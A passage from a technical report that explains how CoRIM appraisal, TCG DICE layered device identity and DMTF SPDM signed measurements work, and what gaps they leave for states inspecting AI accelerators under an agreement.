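3. It compares these claims with the reference values. If they match, it enters the matching claims a second time, now on the authority of the reference value provider.
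4. It applies the endorsements and enters their claims on the authority of the endorser.

The record therefore shows who vouches for each claim. In the third phase, the verifier copies the claim from the evidence, because copying the reference values would record a list of ten possible hashes as though the device had all ten.

The draft gives an example with two fictitious companies, a manufacturer called Acme and a certifier. Acme's CoRIM file lists two acceptable hashes for a software component, one beginning with 9a27 and one with a3fe. In a conditional endorsement in its own file, the certifier states that a device of this model holds security certificate 1234567890123 - 12345 if the component has the 9a27 hash. A device then sends signed evidence containing the 9a27 hash.

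After checking the signatures, the verifier enters the device's claim in the record. The claim matches Acme's first reference value, so the verifier enters it again on Acme's authority. Acme's other reference value doesn't match, and the verifier moves on. The certifier's condition does match, so the verifier adds the certificate number. The finished record has three entries:

| Claim | Who stands behind it | Type of entry |
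|---|---|---|
| Hash 9a27... | The device | Evidence |
| Hash 9a27... | Acme | Reference value match |
| Certificate 1234567890123 - 12345 | The certifier | Endorsement |

If the device had reported the a3fe hash, Acme would still stand behind the claim, but the record would contain no certificate. If it had reported a hash unknown to both companies, the record would contain only the device's own claim.

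The verifier decides whether to reject a device for running unknown firmware only after the four phases, when it applies its owner's policy to the record. The draft doesn't specify this stage in detail. Two states could run the same CoRIM software on the same files, obtain identical records and still reach opposite verdicts, but they would know that their policies caused the disagreement.

Identical records also require both verifiers to convert the evidence into the internal form in the same way. The draft leaves that conversion to profiles and other documents.

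### How finished CoRIM is

Version 12 of the CoRIM draft, dated November 1, 2026, is more than 160 pages long. It was still in working group last call, when members make their final comments before the group sends a draft to the steering group. The working group had opened the last call on October 27, 2025.

Version 12 still contains notes in which Birkholz and colleagues question their own text. Under the rules for the fourth phase, an endorsement's condition can match any entry in the record, including one that rests on a reference value. In a note in the worked example, they say this appears to be incorrect. Excluding entries that rest on reference values could change a verdict. If the certifier's condition requires Acme to have confirmed the hash, only the entry on Acme's authority meets it, so a verifier that ignored that entry would never add the certificate. Another note is a reminder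 to check where the rules for comparing authorities apply.

Reviewers of the draft *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* have mostly objected to its length and difficulty. In an August 2025 assessment recorded in the draft's history, its document shepherd, Michael Richardson, called it necessary and well designed, but also "quite complex/tedious". Almost all its implementers were also its authors, and he thought it would benefit from another implementation. An area director requested an early security review in November 2025, but the history showed no completed review by March 9, 2026.

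Fioccola (2026) reviewed version 9 of the CoRIM draft for the IETF's operations directorate and described the concerns as minor. The main one was that the draft had no section on how organizations would deploy and manage CoRIM, including backward compatibility. Version 12 doesn't have one either. Fioccola also asked whether a large part of the draft could become a separate document. The working group had set a March 2026 milestone for splitting the draft, but version 12 still combines the file format with the appraisal procedure.

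The main implementation of CoRIM comes from Veraison, the open-source project in which Sokolov found the missing nonce check. Birkholz and colleagues describe it as "alpha" in maturity and compatible with version 6 of the draft, which dates from October 2024. In April 2026, a developer with the username mingweishih submitted a separate implementation of version 10 to a Microsoft Azure code repository. It covered all nine types of statement and included 631 tests, but the submission was closed without being merged. Until the IETF publishes a final version, an agreement that relied on CoRIM would have to specify a draft version.

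### CoSERV, a way to request the data

A verifier that handles many types of device needs endorsements and reference values from many manufacturers. Some manufacturers run their own services to supply them, as NVIDIA does for its manifests, and a verifier may need new code for each service. *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes CoSERV, a common format for the requests and replies. A verifier could use CoSERV to ask one company about an accelerator and another about a processor, and read both replies with the same code.

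CoSERV is also a working-group draft. Version 7, from July 6, 2026, is 89 pages long. In October 2025, Howard and colleagues, who included employees of Arm, AMD, Fujitsu and Alibaba Cloud, intended the draft to become an Informational RFC. Programmers have already implemented its data model and programming interface in Go.

A common format makes it easier to put a server between the verifier and the manufacturers, but that server could withhold data. For example, Thaler and colleagues note that a CoSERV server might deliver an old endorsement and withhold the newer one. The manufacturer's signature would let the verifier detect an altered endorsement, but not a missing one. Thaler and colleagues therefore recommend using as few intermediaries as possible.

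An inspecting body that requests data directly from the manufacturer over a mutually authenticated connection reveals its identity, and may also reveal which product it is inspecting. It could hide the product by regularly downloading the data for every product under the agreement, which would also keep its copies reasonably up to date.

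## How TCG DICE builds a device's identity in layers

A manufacturer can vouch for a chip's signing key only if the chip keeps that key secret from everyone else, including anyone who replaces its firmware. DICE does this without a TPM by giving altered firmware a different key, so it can't sign as the original.

### A secret that only the first code can read

Each DICE device contains a Unique Device Secret (UDS), a long number that no other device should share. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), only the DICE engine may read it. The engine runs first after every reset, typically as code in read-only memory, and does the following:

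1. It hashes the code that will run next.
2. It combines this hash with the UDS to compute a second secret, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI).
3. It locks the UDS until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
4. It puts the CDI where only the measured code can reach it, and starts that code.

Hardware enforces the lock because any later software might be malicious and try to read the UDS. For example, the manufacturer could use memory that can be read only once after each reset, or a circuit that checks whether the processor is executing the engine's instructions. Resetting the chip doesn't help an attacker, because a reset also restarts the engine, which locks the UDS again.

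A debug port lets engineers read a chip's memory, so it could be used to bypass the lock. While the port is on, any attempt to read the UDS must fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros. This applies even to the engine, so a chip in debug mode can't compute its usual CDI or prove its usual identity.

The code that runs after the engine is called layer 0, or the "First Measured Code". Older versions of the specification called it the "First Mutable Code", but the Trusted Computing Group renamed it because some devices keep it in read-only memory, where nobody can change it.

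### From one secret to the next

The specification gives two formulas for the CDI. The stronger one is

CDI₀ = HMAC(UDS, H(L₀))

where

- L₀ is the code of layer 0,
- H is a hash function such as SHA-256,
- HMAC is a keyed hash, which turns a secret key (here the UDS) and a message (here the hash of layer 0) into a number that nobody can compute without the key, and
- CDI₀ is the secret that the engine hands to layer 0.

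Nobody can work backwards from CDI₀ to the UDS, even if they know the hash of layer 0.

The other formula is CDI₀ = H(UDS ‖ H(L₀)), where ‖ joins two strings of data end to end. It provides only about half as many bits of security with the same hash function. Manufacturers may use either formula, because the CDI never leaves the device and no other machine has to compute it.

Layer 0 then does for layer 1 what the engine did for layer 0, and so on up. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) describes this step in words. With HMAC, it becomes

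CDIₙ₊₁ = HMAC(CDIₙ, H(Lₙ₊₁)), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

where Lₙ₊₁ is the code of the next layer and CDIₙ is the current layer's secret. For a device with three layers, the last secret is

CDI₂ = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(UDS, H(L₀)), H(L₁)), H(L₂)).

DICE uses the UDS only in the innermost step. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed version of the scheme, also uses the UDS only once and forbids changeable software from reading it.

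Each layer must also delete its own secrets before it starts the next one. If layer 1 left CDI₁ in memory, a malicious layer 2 could read it and impersonate layer 1. The hardware protects only the UDS from later layers, so the other secrets are safe only if each layer's software deletes them correctly.

### The device key, the alias key and their certificates

A remote verifier can't check a CDI, because it would have to know the secret. The device therefore turns its CDIs into key pairs, whose public halves it can reveal. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE*, give these formulas for the two pairs that layer 0 creates:

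- DeviceID key pair = KDF(CDI₀)
- Alias key pair = KDF(CDI₀, H(L₁))

KDF is a key derivation function, which always produces the same key pair from the same input.

The DeviceID key is the device's long-term identity. It depends on the UDS and layer 0, so it stays the same as long as layer 0 does, which in most deployments is meant to be the device's whole life. In the factory, layer 0 outputs a certificate signing request, a signed message that contains the DeviceID public key. The manufacturer collects the request and issues a certificate for the key without needing the private key.

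The alias key belongs to layer 1 and changes with every update of layer 1. Layer 0 certifies each new alias key, so the manufacturer does not have to issue a new certificate to every device after every update. Layer 0 uses the DeviceID private key to sign a certificate that contains the alias public key and the hash of layer 1. The Trusted Computing Group calls code that issues certificates inside a device an embedded certificate authority. Layer 1 can also act as one and certify a key for layer 2.

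The verifier follows the chain from the manufacturer's root key to the DeviceID key, then to the alias key, and so on up. Layer 1 receives the alias private key but never the DeviceID private key, so a malicious Layer 1 can't issue itself a certificate with a false hash.

Layer 1 signs the verifier's nonce with the alias key to show that the device is present. The signature is also evidence about the firmware, because a chip that had started with a different layer 1 wouldn't have this key. A 2018 Trusted Computing Group reference document calls this "implicit" identity-based attestation. But a verifier doesn't know in advance which public key goes with which firmware on each of thousands of chips, so the certificate also includes the hash.

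A device's owner can add certificates to those from the manufacturer. The Trusted Computing Group calls the manufacturer's certificates "initial" and those issued later by the owner's certificate authority "local". If a data center's owner agreed, an inspecting body could issue local certificates to the chips it had counted in order to register them.

Many DICE devices have no secure clock, so they can't give their certificates a meaningful expiry date. By convention, they enter the last second of the year 9999 to show that there is none. When the firmware changes, the device stops using its old certificate, as the Trusted Computing Group assumes, but that certificate can still pass a check elsewhere if somebody has kept the private key.

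### What happens when one byte changes

Suppose an accelerator has a small bootloader as layer 0, its main firmware as layer 1 and a management program as layer 2. Someone then changes one byte of the main firmware and restarts the chip.

| Item | Computed from | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| UDS | Nothing (set in the factory) | Same |
| CDI₀ | UDS, layer 0 | Same |
| DeviceID key | CDI₀ | Same |
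| Manufacturer's certificate | DeviceID public key | Same |
| CDI₁ | CDI₀, layer 1 | New |
| Alias key for layer 1 | CDI₀, layer 1 | New |
| Certificate for layer 1 | Alias public key, hash of layer 1 | New, with the same signer |
| Hash of layer 2 | Layer 2 | Same |
| CDI₂ | CDI₁, layer 2 | New |
| Key for layer 2 | CDI₁, layer 2 | New |
| Certificate for layer 2 | Layer 2's public key and hash | New, with a new signing key |

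A change in one layer changes the secrets of all the layers after it (Trusted Computing Group, 2023). If layer 1's code changes, for example, layer 2 gets a new secret and a new key even though its own code hasn't changed. The verifier can still recognize the chip by its DeviceID key, but it sees an unfamiliar hash for layer 1.

DICE doesn't stop the altered firmware from running, so many devices also check the firmware's signature. In Caliptra, a root of trust built into larger chips, code in read-only memory checks the firmware images against a signed manifest, and the first-stage firmware then derives the DICE identity of the main firmware, according to *Mjolnir* (2026). A signature check alone would accept an old version with a known flaw, because the manufacturer signed it. With DICE, the old version has its own key and hash, so the verifier can tell it from the current one.

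If the changed byte were in layer 0, every item in the table except the UDS and the hash of layer 2 would change. The manufacturer's certificate would no longer match the DeviceID key, so the device would need a new certificate. Tao and colleagues warn that a manufacturer might have to recall devices to issue new certificates, which is a good reason to keep layer 0 small and avoid changing it.

The layers also limit the damage from a stolen key. Suppose version 5 of the main firmware has a flaw that lets the operator copy the alias private key. The operator could then sign nonces on a laptop and present the genuine certificate for version 5, while the chip ran something else. An update to version 6 gives the chip a new alias key, which the operator can't compute without CDI₀. But the stolen key still works for version 5, so the verifier has to stop accepting that version.

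One way to do so is a certificate revocation list, on which an issuer normally identifies each withdrawn certificate by its serial number. The Trusted Computing Group's July 2026 draft of the *DICE Attestation Architecture* also allows an entry that describes firmware. The verifier then rejects any certificate with a matching firmware description, so a single entry could cover version 5 on every chip whose certificate describes it the same way.

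### The DiceTcbInfo extension

DICE uses X.509 certificates, which allow extra fields called extensions. One layer uses the DiceTcbInfo extension to describe the next. TCB stands for trusted computing base, the parts of a device that its security depends on. The draft defines the twelve fields below. The example shows what layer 0 of an accelerator from the fictitious manufacturer Acme might report about layer 1.

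| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vendor | Who created the measurement | Acme |
| model | Product name that goes with the measurement | Accelerator X |
| version | Revision of the measured code | 5.2 |
| svn | Security version number | 7 |
| layer | DICE layer that goes with the measurement | 1 |
| index | Number that tells apart several parts of the same type | 0 |
| fwids | List of firmware digests (hashes), each with its algorithm | SHA-256, 9a27… |
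| flags | Operating states, one bit each | 0000001 |
| flagsMask | Which of the flags carry a meaning | 0101001 |
| vendorInfo | Any other state, in the vendor's own format | Absent |
| type | Machine-readable description of the measurement | Absent |
| integrityRegisters | Named series of digests, such as a log of updates | Absent |

The "vendor" field identifies whoever made the measurement, which may not be the company that wrote the measured firmware. A verifier that assumes the field identifies the firmware's author could pick the wrong reference values.

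The first seven flag bits stand, in order, for "not configured", "not secure", "recovery", "debug", "not replay protected", "not integrity protected" and "not runtime measured". The mask in the example selects the second, fourth and seventh. The second and fourth flags are 0, so layer 0 asserts that layer 1 isn't insecure and that nobody can debug it. The seventh is 1, meaning the device doesn't measure layer 1 again after loading it. The third flag is also 0, but the mask doesn't select it, so the verifier can't tell from it whether the device is in recovery.

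A verifier has to read the flags together with the mask. If the debug bit is 0 in both, the verifier doesn't know whether debugging is possible, even though the flag alone suggests that it's off. If the whole mask is missing, the verifier must treat every flag as meaningful. An inspecting body that wanted to exclude debug mode would have to require a definite "off".

All twelve fields are optional, so two manufacturers could both follow the draft and report little in common. For example, one might report only a digest, and the other a digest, a version and flags. The draft also allows other ways to put the same information into a certificate.

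### Whatever enters the CDI must be reported

The only firm requirement for the evidence is that it include anything able to change the CDI. If the CDI changes, at least one reported value must have changed too, and vice versa. Only values that are physically unchangeable on the device are exempt.

Suppose a manufacturer mixes two things into an accelerator's CDI: the firmware's hash and a setting that turns the chip's fast links to other chips on or off. Without the rule, the chip might report only the hash. Turning the links on would then give it a new key, but the verifier would see the same hash and couldn't tell what had changed. Under the rule, the certificate must also include the setting.

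The opposite mismatch, where the chip reports the setting but leaves it out of the CDI, would be worse. Somebody could turn the links on and the chip would still have the key from when they were off, so an old certificate would still work with the new setting. The Trusted Computing Group warns that evidence is probably inaccurate if the key doesn't depend on the CDI, or the CDI doesn't reflect the device's real condition.

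The rule has a gap that matters for inspections, because the hardware specification requires the engine to measure the code of layer 0 but makes measuring hardware state and configuration optional. A manufacturer could obey the rule and still leave the setting for the links out of both the CDI and the evidence. States that cared about the setting would have to name it in their agreement. They would also have to examine the design to confirm that a chip follows the rule, because the CDI is secret and the evidence alone can't show this.

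### Where manufacturers still differ

Manufacturers don't yet fully agree on how to describe firmware, as the July 2026 draft, version 1.3 RC1, shows. Its cover carries a warning not to design products from it. The Trusted Computing Group last updated the published version in January 2026.

Software recognizes an extension by its object identifier, a registered sequence of numbers. The identifier for DiceTcbInfo is 2.23.133.5.4.1, but some vendors were already using it for their own formats before the Trusted Computing Group defined DiceTcbInfo. When a verifier finds this identifier, the extension may therefore contain something other than the twelve fields.

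The draft offers these vendors a second identifier, DiceTcbInfoAlias, for an extension with the same contents. A vendor with older, nonconforming devices can use the alias in its conforming ones. The vendor must also tell verifiers how to recognize the older devices, for example by the company name in the certificate's issuer field. Every verifier then needs a special rule for each such vendor, and verifiers in two states would have to apply the same rules to interpret a certificate the same way.

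The other detail is how to compute a digest, which the draft leaves to the endorsements. It notes that the device and the verifier have to use the same method. One manufacturer might hash the whole firmware file, while another might leave out the header or hash the code as it appears in memory after loading. Each method gives a different digest for the same firmware. When Tao and colleagues wrote their implementation, the specification didn't say exactly what to measure, so their code takes the digest of layer 1 as an input instead of computing it.

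A company that gets its reference values from the manufacturer may never notice, since it only has to compare two numbers. A state that had inspected the firmware's source code would want to compute the digest itself, to be sure that the chip runs that code. It would need the manufacturer's exact method, which an agreement could require manufacturers to publish.

The choice of hash algorithm is an easier problem. Each digest is labeled with its algorithm, which must match the one used for the reference values. The draft also allows algorithms that the Trusted Computing Group hasn't defined. The integrityRegisters field can hold several digests of the same code, so a chip could report both an American SHA-256 digest and a Chinese SM3 digest.

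Devices can also report debug mode in several ways. A device may set the flag, use the vendorInfo field, provide evidence in another format, load different firmware with a different digest, or withhold the next layer's CDI. A verifier has to know which of these a product uses before it can conclude anything from a missing flag.

### What researchers have proved about DICE code

All of this depends on a few thousand lines of code that run before any other protection is in place. If the engine leaked the UDS or layer 0 put the wrong hash in a certificate, the evidence would look valid but could not be trusted. Several groups have used formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification.

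The most complete work is by Tao and colleagues, who wrote and verified an implementation of both the DICE engine and layer 0. They proved four things about it:

- The code computes the right CDI, keys and certificates.
- It makes no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.
- Its sequence of instructions and memory accesses doesn't depend on the secrets, so an attacker can't learn them by timing the program or watching the processor's cache.
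- Two different certificates never have the same encoding.

Without the last property, two different certificates could have the same bytes, and an attacker might write malicious firmware whose certificate could be mistaken for the permitted version's. Certificates also accounted for most of the code and proof. The engine needed 533 lines and layer 0 needed 24,241, of which 16,564 were for the certificate library.

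The verified version was no slower or larger than an unverified one. On a small commercial processor, the verified engine ran in 689 milliseconds, compared with 786 for the unverified one, and layer 0 ran in 208 milliseconds, compared with 313. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to a faster signature algorithm and a simpler certificate library, so these results don't show that verification makes code faster.

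The proofs leave out the processor-specific code, which came to 815 lines of C and 38 lines of assembly on the test device and includes the code that locks the UDS. The proofs cover an older certificate extension, which holds the DeviceID public key and a firmware hash, and would need to be extended to cover DiceTcbInfo.

In *Applying Modern Verification Techniques to a Root-of-Trust Bootloader*, Gordon and Weinhold (2025) started from an existing DICE bootloader and proved one property, that each stage deletes its own secrets before it starts the next. The proof has about half as many lines as the program. It relies on large libraries that Gordon and Weinhold didn't verify and on 53 lines of assembly, which do part of the erasing. It also assumes that no stage has made a stray copy of its secrets, and it doesn't cover the hardware lock on the UDS.

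Larger chips often have several components that start separately. A DICE Protection Environment is a service that keeps these components' secrets and derives their keys, so the components never handle a CDI themselves. In *PulseCore*, Ebner, Martínez and colleagues (2025) verified a basic DICE Protection Environment in about 3,000 lines. They proved that it accepts each component's layers only in the right order, and that work for one component can't interfere with work for another.

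These results make a software bug in the verified parts very unlikely, but they are less useful against an operator with a laboratory. Tao and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that cause faults by disturbing the chip's operation, attacks that read secrets with an electron microscope, and tampering in the factory.

### Trust that the device cannot provide

The UDS is the weakest point because all the device's keys are derived from it. Firmware hashes aren't secret, so anyone with a copy of a chip's UDS could compute those keys on a laptop and sign evidence for any firmware. AMD's processors don't use DICE, but they also derive a signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from one generation of these processors, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. The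 flaws were in the surrounding firmware, and the key derivation was sound.

A copy of the UDS may also exist from the start. The hardware specification lets the manufacturer choose how to install the secret and allows for the possibility that the manufacturer or the owner knows it. The device that Tao and colleagues tested generates its own UDS from a hardware random number generator the first time it starts, so the factory doesn't have to handle the secret. An agreement could require this method, but the evidence from a chip wouldn't show whether the manufacturer had used it.

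The evidence can't describe the engine either. Some devices have an engine that is permanently fixed at the factory, while others let the manufacturer update it. The Trusted Computing Group states that such updates don't enter the CDI and that customers have to trust them. A government that controlled the manufacturer could have it send out an engine that leaks the UDS without changing any hash or key. An inspecting body would have good reason to insist on an engine that nobody can update.

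According to the Trusted Computing Group's July 2026 draft, some of the trust in a device ultimately has to come from "non-automated means", such as design reviews, audits of the manufacturing process and physical security. A company usually leaves these to the manufacturer. Rival states would have to decide, before the chips were made, whose engineers may review the design and enter the factory, because a later inspection can't easily show who saw a secret during production.

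## How DMTF SPDM obtains signed measurements

In SPDM, a requester, such as a server's main processor, asks a responder, in this case the accelerator, for certificates and signed measurements. The accelerator's signing key can come from DICE but doesn't have to, because DMTF lets manufacturers decide how to create a device's keys.

In an inspection, the requester would normally be part of the operator's server, and the operator would pass the accelerator's replies to the inspector. SPDM protects an honest requester from counterfeit devices and attackers on the connection, but an inspector also has to guard against a dishonest requester, which requires additional checks.

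### Agreeing on a version, capabilities and algorithms

Every SPDM message begins with four bytes that give the protocol version, the message type and two parameters. The first request, GET_VERSION, has only these four bytes: 10 84 00 00. It always uses the version 1.0 format, so old and new devices can all read it. The device replies with the versions it supports, and the requester should choose the newest one that both sides support. Without this step, the two sides might interpret the same bytes differently. GET_VERSION also restarts the connection, which ends any open sessions and clears all previously negotiated settings.

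The requester sends GET_CAPABILITIES to find out what the device can do. The reply consists mainly of flags. One flag shows whether the device can sign measurements, send them only unsigned, or not send them at all. Another shows whether it takes new measurements for every request or may return those from its last restart. If it may return old ones, a requester that wants new measurements has to restart the device first. The reply also gives a time limit for cryptographic work, so the requester knows how long to wait for a signature. The limit is given as a power of two, so a value of 20 means 2²⁰ microseconds, or about one second.

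In NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, the requester lists the algorithms it supports, and the device picks one for each purpose. In DMTF's example, the requester offers the hash functions SHA-384 and SHA3-384. The device supports SHA-256 and SHA-384, so it picks SHA-384. If the two have no algorithm in common, the device reports that it selected none, and it should answer later requests with an error. Without this negotiation, the device might produce a signature that the requester can't verify.

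The device alone chooses the hash function for its measurements, because the request has no field for listing acceptable ones. A Chinese verifier might therefore get a connection that uses the Chinese algorithms SM2 and SM3 but receive firmware digests computed with SHA-384. It would then need reference values also computed with SHA-384.

### Certificates and the challenge

A device can store up to eight certificate chains, in slots numbered 0 to 7. The requester can send GET_DIGESTS to get a hash of each chain and compare it with the hashes of chains it has saved. If a hash matches, the requester doesn't have to download that chain again. This message is optional because it only saves time.

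The requester uses GET_CERTIFICATE to fetch the certificate chain from one slot, in pieces if necessary. For example, if the requester asks for up to 4,096 bytes but the device can send only 2,048 at a time, the device sends the first 2,048 bytes and reports that 512 remain. The requester then asks for the rest and checks the chain. Without the chain, the requester couldn't tell whether the device's public key belonged to a genuine accelerator. Certificates aren't needed if the manufacturer installs the device's public key in the requester beforehand, in a secure place such as the factory.

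Slot 0 holds the default certificate chain, and system builders or owners can add others. All of a device's chains for a given algorithm end in the same key, unless the device supports several keys for that algorithm. Two states could therefore each certify the same accelerator under their own root key, and each state's verifier could use that state's slot. The states would not have to agree on a common certificate authority, but the accelerator would have to support the optional message for installing certificates.

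Certificates are public, so anyone can copy a chain and present it. To detect this, the requester sends a CHALLENGE request containing a slot number and a 32-byte nonce. The device returns a signature made with that slot's private key, which an impostor with a copied chain doesn't have.

The reply also contains a 32-byte nonce from the device. The requester's nonce prevents replay, but without the device's nonce, a malicious requester might choose the entire text that the device signs and misuse the signature elsewhere.

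The requester can also ask for a summary hash in the same reply. The device computes this hash from all its measurements, or only from those of the components its security depends on. A verifier that knows the correct summary hash can check the device with a single comparison. But if the comparison fails, the verifier can't tell which component has changed.

### Requesting the measurements

A device presents its measurements in numbered blocks. The requester sends GET_MEASUREMENTS to ask how many blocks there are, or to request one or all of them. To get a signature, it includes a new 32-byte nonce and the certificate slot number. The device returns the blocks in numerical order, followed by its own nonce, any extra vendor data and the signature.

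A request for signed measurements takes 45 bytes, and a reply with one SHA-256 measurement, no vendor data and a 64-byte signature takes 153 bytes. Without this exchange, the requester would know which device it had reached but not what the device was running, unless the device's certificates also described its firmware, as DICE certificates do.

For a remote inspection, the nonce must come from the inspector, not the operator's server. The inspector also needs exact copies of the messages that the signature covers, including the requests, since these show which blocks the server requested. A server that requested only block 2, for example, might be hiding the contents of the other blocks. The inspecting body could require the server to always request all blocks.

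If an update is waiting to take effect, the requester can also ask for the measurements that will apply after the update. An inspector who overlooks this option could mistake them for the current measurements. Suppose an agreement permits firmware version 5 but not version 4. An operator running version 4 loads version 5 as an update for the next restart, and its server requests the future measurements. The accelerator returns the hash of version 5 with a valid signature while still running version 4. The verifier must check the request, which the signature covers, to see whether the server chose this option, because the measurement block looks the same either way.

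If firmware changes during the exchange, DMTF also requires the device to ignore or reject any request outside a secure session from the time the change takes effect until the requester starts again with GET_VERSION. This prevents the requester from mistaking an agreement reached with the old firmware for one reached with the new.

### What each signature covers

The device signs its measurements as part of a transcript, a string that joins the messages it has exchanged with the requester. The requester builds its own transcript from the messages it sent and received. If an attacker has changed even one bit in transit, the two transcripts differ and the signature check fails.

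The challenge and the measurements have separate transcripts:

- Challenge transcript = V ‖ D ‖ C
- Measurement transcript = V ‖ Q₁ ‖ R₁ ‖ … ‖ Qₙ ‖ Rₙ

where

- V is the six messages about versions, capabilities and algorithms,
- D is the messages about digests and certificates, if the requester sent any,
- C is the challenge and its reply, without the signature,
- Qᵢ is the i-th measurement request, and
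- Rᵢ is the reply to it, without the signature.

The signature on the measurements is then

Signature = Sign(private key, measurement transcript, "measurements signing").

The label at the end differs from the one for challenges, so nobody can pass off a signature on a challenge as a signature on measurements.

Both transcripts begin with V, which protects the negotiation. Suppose both sides support versions 1.2 to 1.4, and an attacker on the connection deletes 1.3 and 1.4 from the device's list to exploit a flaw in 1.2. The device's transcript contains the full list it sent, while the requester's contains the shortened list it received. Because the transcripts differ, the signature check fails and the requester detects the attack.

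This protection fails if there is no signature to check. An attacker could change the capability flags so that the device appears unable to sign. A requester that then accepted unsigned measurements would never detect the change, so its policy must require a signature. The transcripts also do not stop a dishonest requester from choosing version 1.2 itself. The inspector's verifier should therefore check the version and algorithms in the transcript as well as the signature.

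The measurement transcript leaves out the digests and certificates. DMTF therefore recommends that the requester complete a challenge before its first measurement request, so that at least one signature covers them.

One signature can cover several measurement requests, which saves the device some work. For example, if the requester asks for blocks 1 and 2 without a signature and then for block 3 with one, the signature covers all three blocks. But if the requester sends a different kind of message after block 2, such as GET_DIGESTS, both sides start a new measurement transcript, and the signature covers only block 3. An attacker could then have altered the first two blocks unnoticed. DMTF advises requesters not to use any measurement until they have checked a signature that covers it.

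### One measurement block, byte by byte

Suppose an accelerator reports the SHA-256 hash of its firmware in block 2. The hash begins with 9a27. The block is 39 bytes long and starts like this:

02 01 23 00 01 20 00 9a 27 …

| Position | Bytes | Field | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 02 | Index | This is block 2 |
| 1 | 01 | Measurement specification | The rest follows DMTF's own format |
| 2–3 | 23 00 | Size of the measurement | 35 bytes follow |
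| 4 | 01 | Value type | A digest of changeable firmware |
| 5–6 | 20 00 | Size of the value | The value has 32 bytes |
| 7–38 | 9a 27 … | Value | The SHA-256 digest |

The sizes are hexadecimal numbers with the lower byte first, so 23 00 means 2 × 16 + 3 = 35. These 35 bytes are the value type (1 byte), the value size (2 bytes) and the value (32 bytes).

The value type combines two facts in a single byte. The highest bit is 0 for a digest and 1 for a raw value. The other seven bits contain one of these codes:

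| Code | What the value describes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Code in read-only memory |
| 1 | Changeable firmware |
| 2 | Hardware configuration |
| 3 | Firmware configuration |
| 4 | Manifest in a free format |
| 5 | Device mode, including debugging |
| 6 | Firmware version |
| 7 | Security version number of the firmware |
| 8 | Running hash of a series of items |
| 9 | Information with no bearing on security |
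| 10 | Manifest with a standard header |

A raw security version number has code 7 and the highest bit set, which gives the byte 0x87. DMTF recommends an eight-byte integer but lets the vendor decide the byte order of raw values. A device might send version 7 as 07 00 00 00 00 00 00 00. A verifier that expected the opposite order would read it as about 5 × 10¹⁷, which would satisfy any realistic minimum version in its policy.

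The requester can ask for raw values or digests, but the device may not return the form requested. A vendor that wants to keep its firmware secret can have the device return only a digest, and some short data structures may be available only in raw form.

The device mode block could be especially useful in an inspection because it can show whether debugging is on, whether it has been on at any time since the last restart, and whether anyone has used "invasive" debugging since the device left manufacturing mode. Invasive debugging might let somebody read or change the device's keys, so an inspector would want to know about it even if it happened years ago. Like the flags in a DICE certificate, each of these entries has a second bit that shows whether the device reports it.

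A running hash (code 8) combines a series of items in a single number. The device starts with H₀ = 0 and computes

Hₖ₊₁ = hash(Hₖ ‖ itemₖ₊₁)

for each new item. A TPM records measurements in the same way. The final number depends on every item and on their order, but the verifier can't recover the items from it. SPDM therefore has a separate measurement extension log, which the requester can fetch from the device. The verifier recomputes the running hash from the log and compares it with the signed value.

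### What the block leaves open

A verifier learns from the example block that some changeable firmware has a hash beginning with 9a27. An accelerator may have separate firmware for its main controller, its memory and its links to other chips, and the block doesn't show which of these was hashed. The verifier has to know which firmware this accelerator model reports at index 2.

DMTF places no requirements on what a device reports at indices 1 to 239. It reserves indices 240 to 254 but has assigned only two of them, 253 for a manifest and 254 for the device mode. Two conforming accelerators, even from the same company, could therefore use index 2 differently, one for its main firmware and the other for a configuration setting.

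A manifest can describe what each index contains, which would let a verifier work this out for itself. However, a verifier can read a free-format manifest only with the vendor's documentation. A manifest with a standard header identifies the company or standards body that defined its format, and that organization decides what the rest contains. The Trusted Computing Group, for example, can use this header for its own structured evidence.

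Vendors also decide how many blocks a device has, which parts of the firmware each digest covers and how to write a firmware version. They can even sell an SPDM device that offers no measurements. A requester that asks for all blocks gets only those the vendor chose to provide. Any SPDM software can split these blocks into fields, but interpreting them takes a separate table for every device model.

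A company can get this table from its supplier. Rival states could require each manufacturer to publish one, or write a profile that assigns a fixed index to every component their agreement covers. A profile would be easier for verifiers, but existing devices might need new firmware to follow it.

### Signature and hash algorithms

SPDM version 1.4.0 includes algorithms in general use around the world, Chinese national standard algorithms, and post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

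| Purpose | General use | Chinese national | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | RSA, ECDSA, EdDSA | SM2 | ML-DSA, SLH-DSA |
| Hashes | SHA-2, SHA-3 | SM3 | None listed separately |
| Agreeing on session keys | Diffie-Hellman | SM2 | ML-KEM |
| Encrypting session messages | AES-GCM, ChaCha20-Poly1305 | SM4-GCM | None listed separately |

SPDM supports RSA keys of 2,048, 3,072 or 4,096 bits, each with two padding schemes. ECDSA can use the curves P-256, P-384 or P-521, and EdDSA can use Ed25519 or Ed448. SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashes can be 256, 384 or 512 bits long, while SM3 hashes are always 256 bits. ML-DSA comes in three strengths and SLH-DSA in twelve variants.

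Post-quantum signatures are much longer than older ones. An SM2 signature takes 64 bytes and an ECDSA signature on P-384 takes 96. ML-DSA signatures take between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, and SLH-DSA signatures between 7,856 and 49,856. Two certificates with the longest SLH-DSA signatures would exceed 65,535 bytes, the limit set by the length fields in the original certificate message. SPDM version 1.4.0 therefore allows larger length fields.

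A device uses only one signature algorithm per connection. It can't sign the same reply with both ML-DSA and ECDSA, which would keep the reply secure if only one of them turned out to be weak. It also can't sign one reply with both SM2 and a US-standardized algorithm. If a chip supports both SM2 and ECDSA, the requester can run the exchange twice, offering only SM2 the first time and only ECDSA the second, so that each state gets a signature it is willing to rely on.

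This wouldn't work for post-quantum signatures, because the list contains only those standardized in the United States. SPDM has room for algorithms from other registries, so China could in principle add one of its own, but the manufacturers would still have to build it into their chips.

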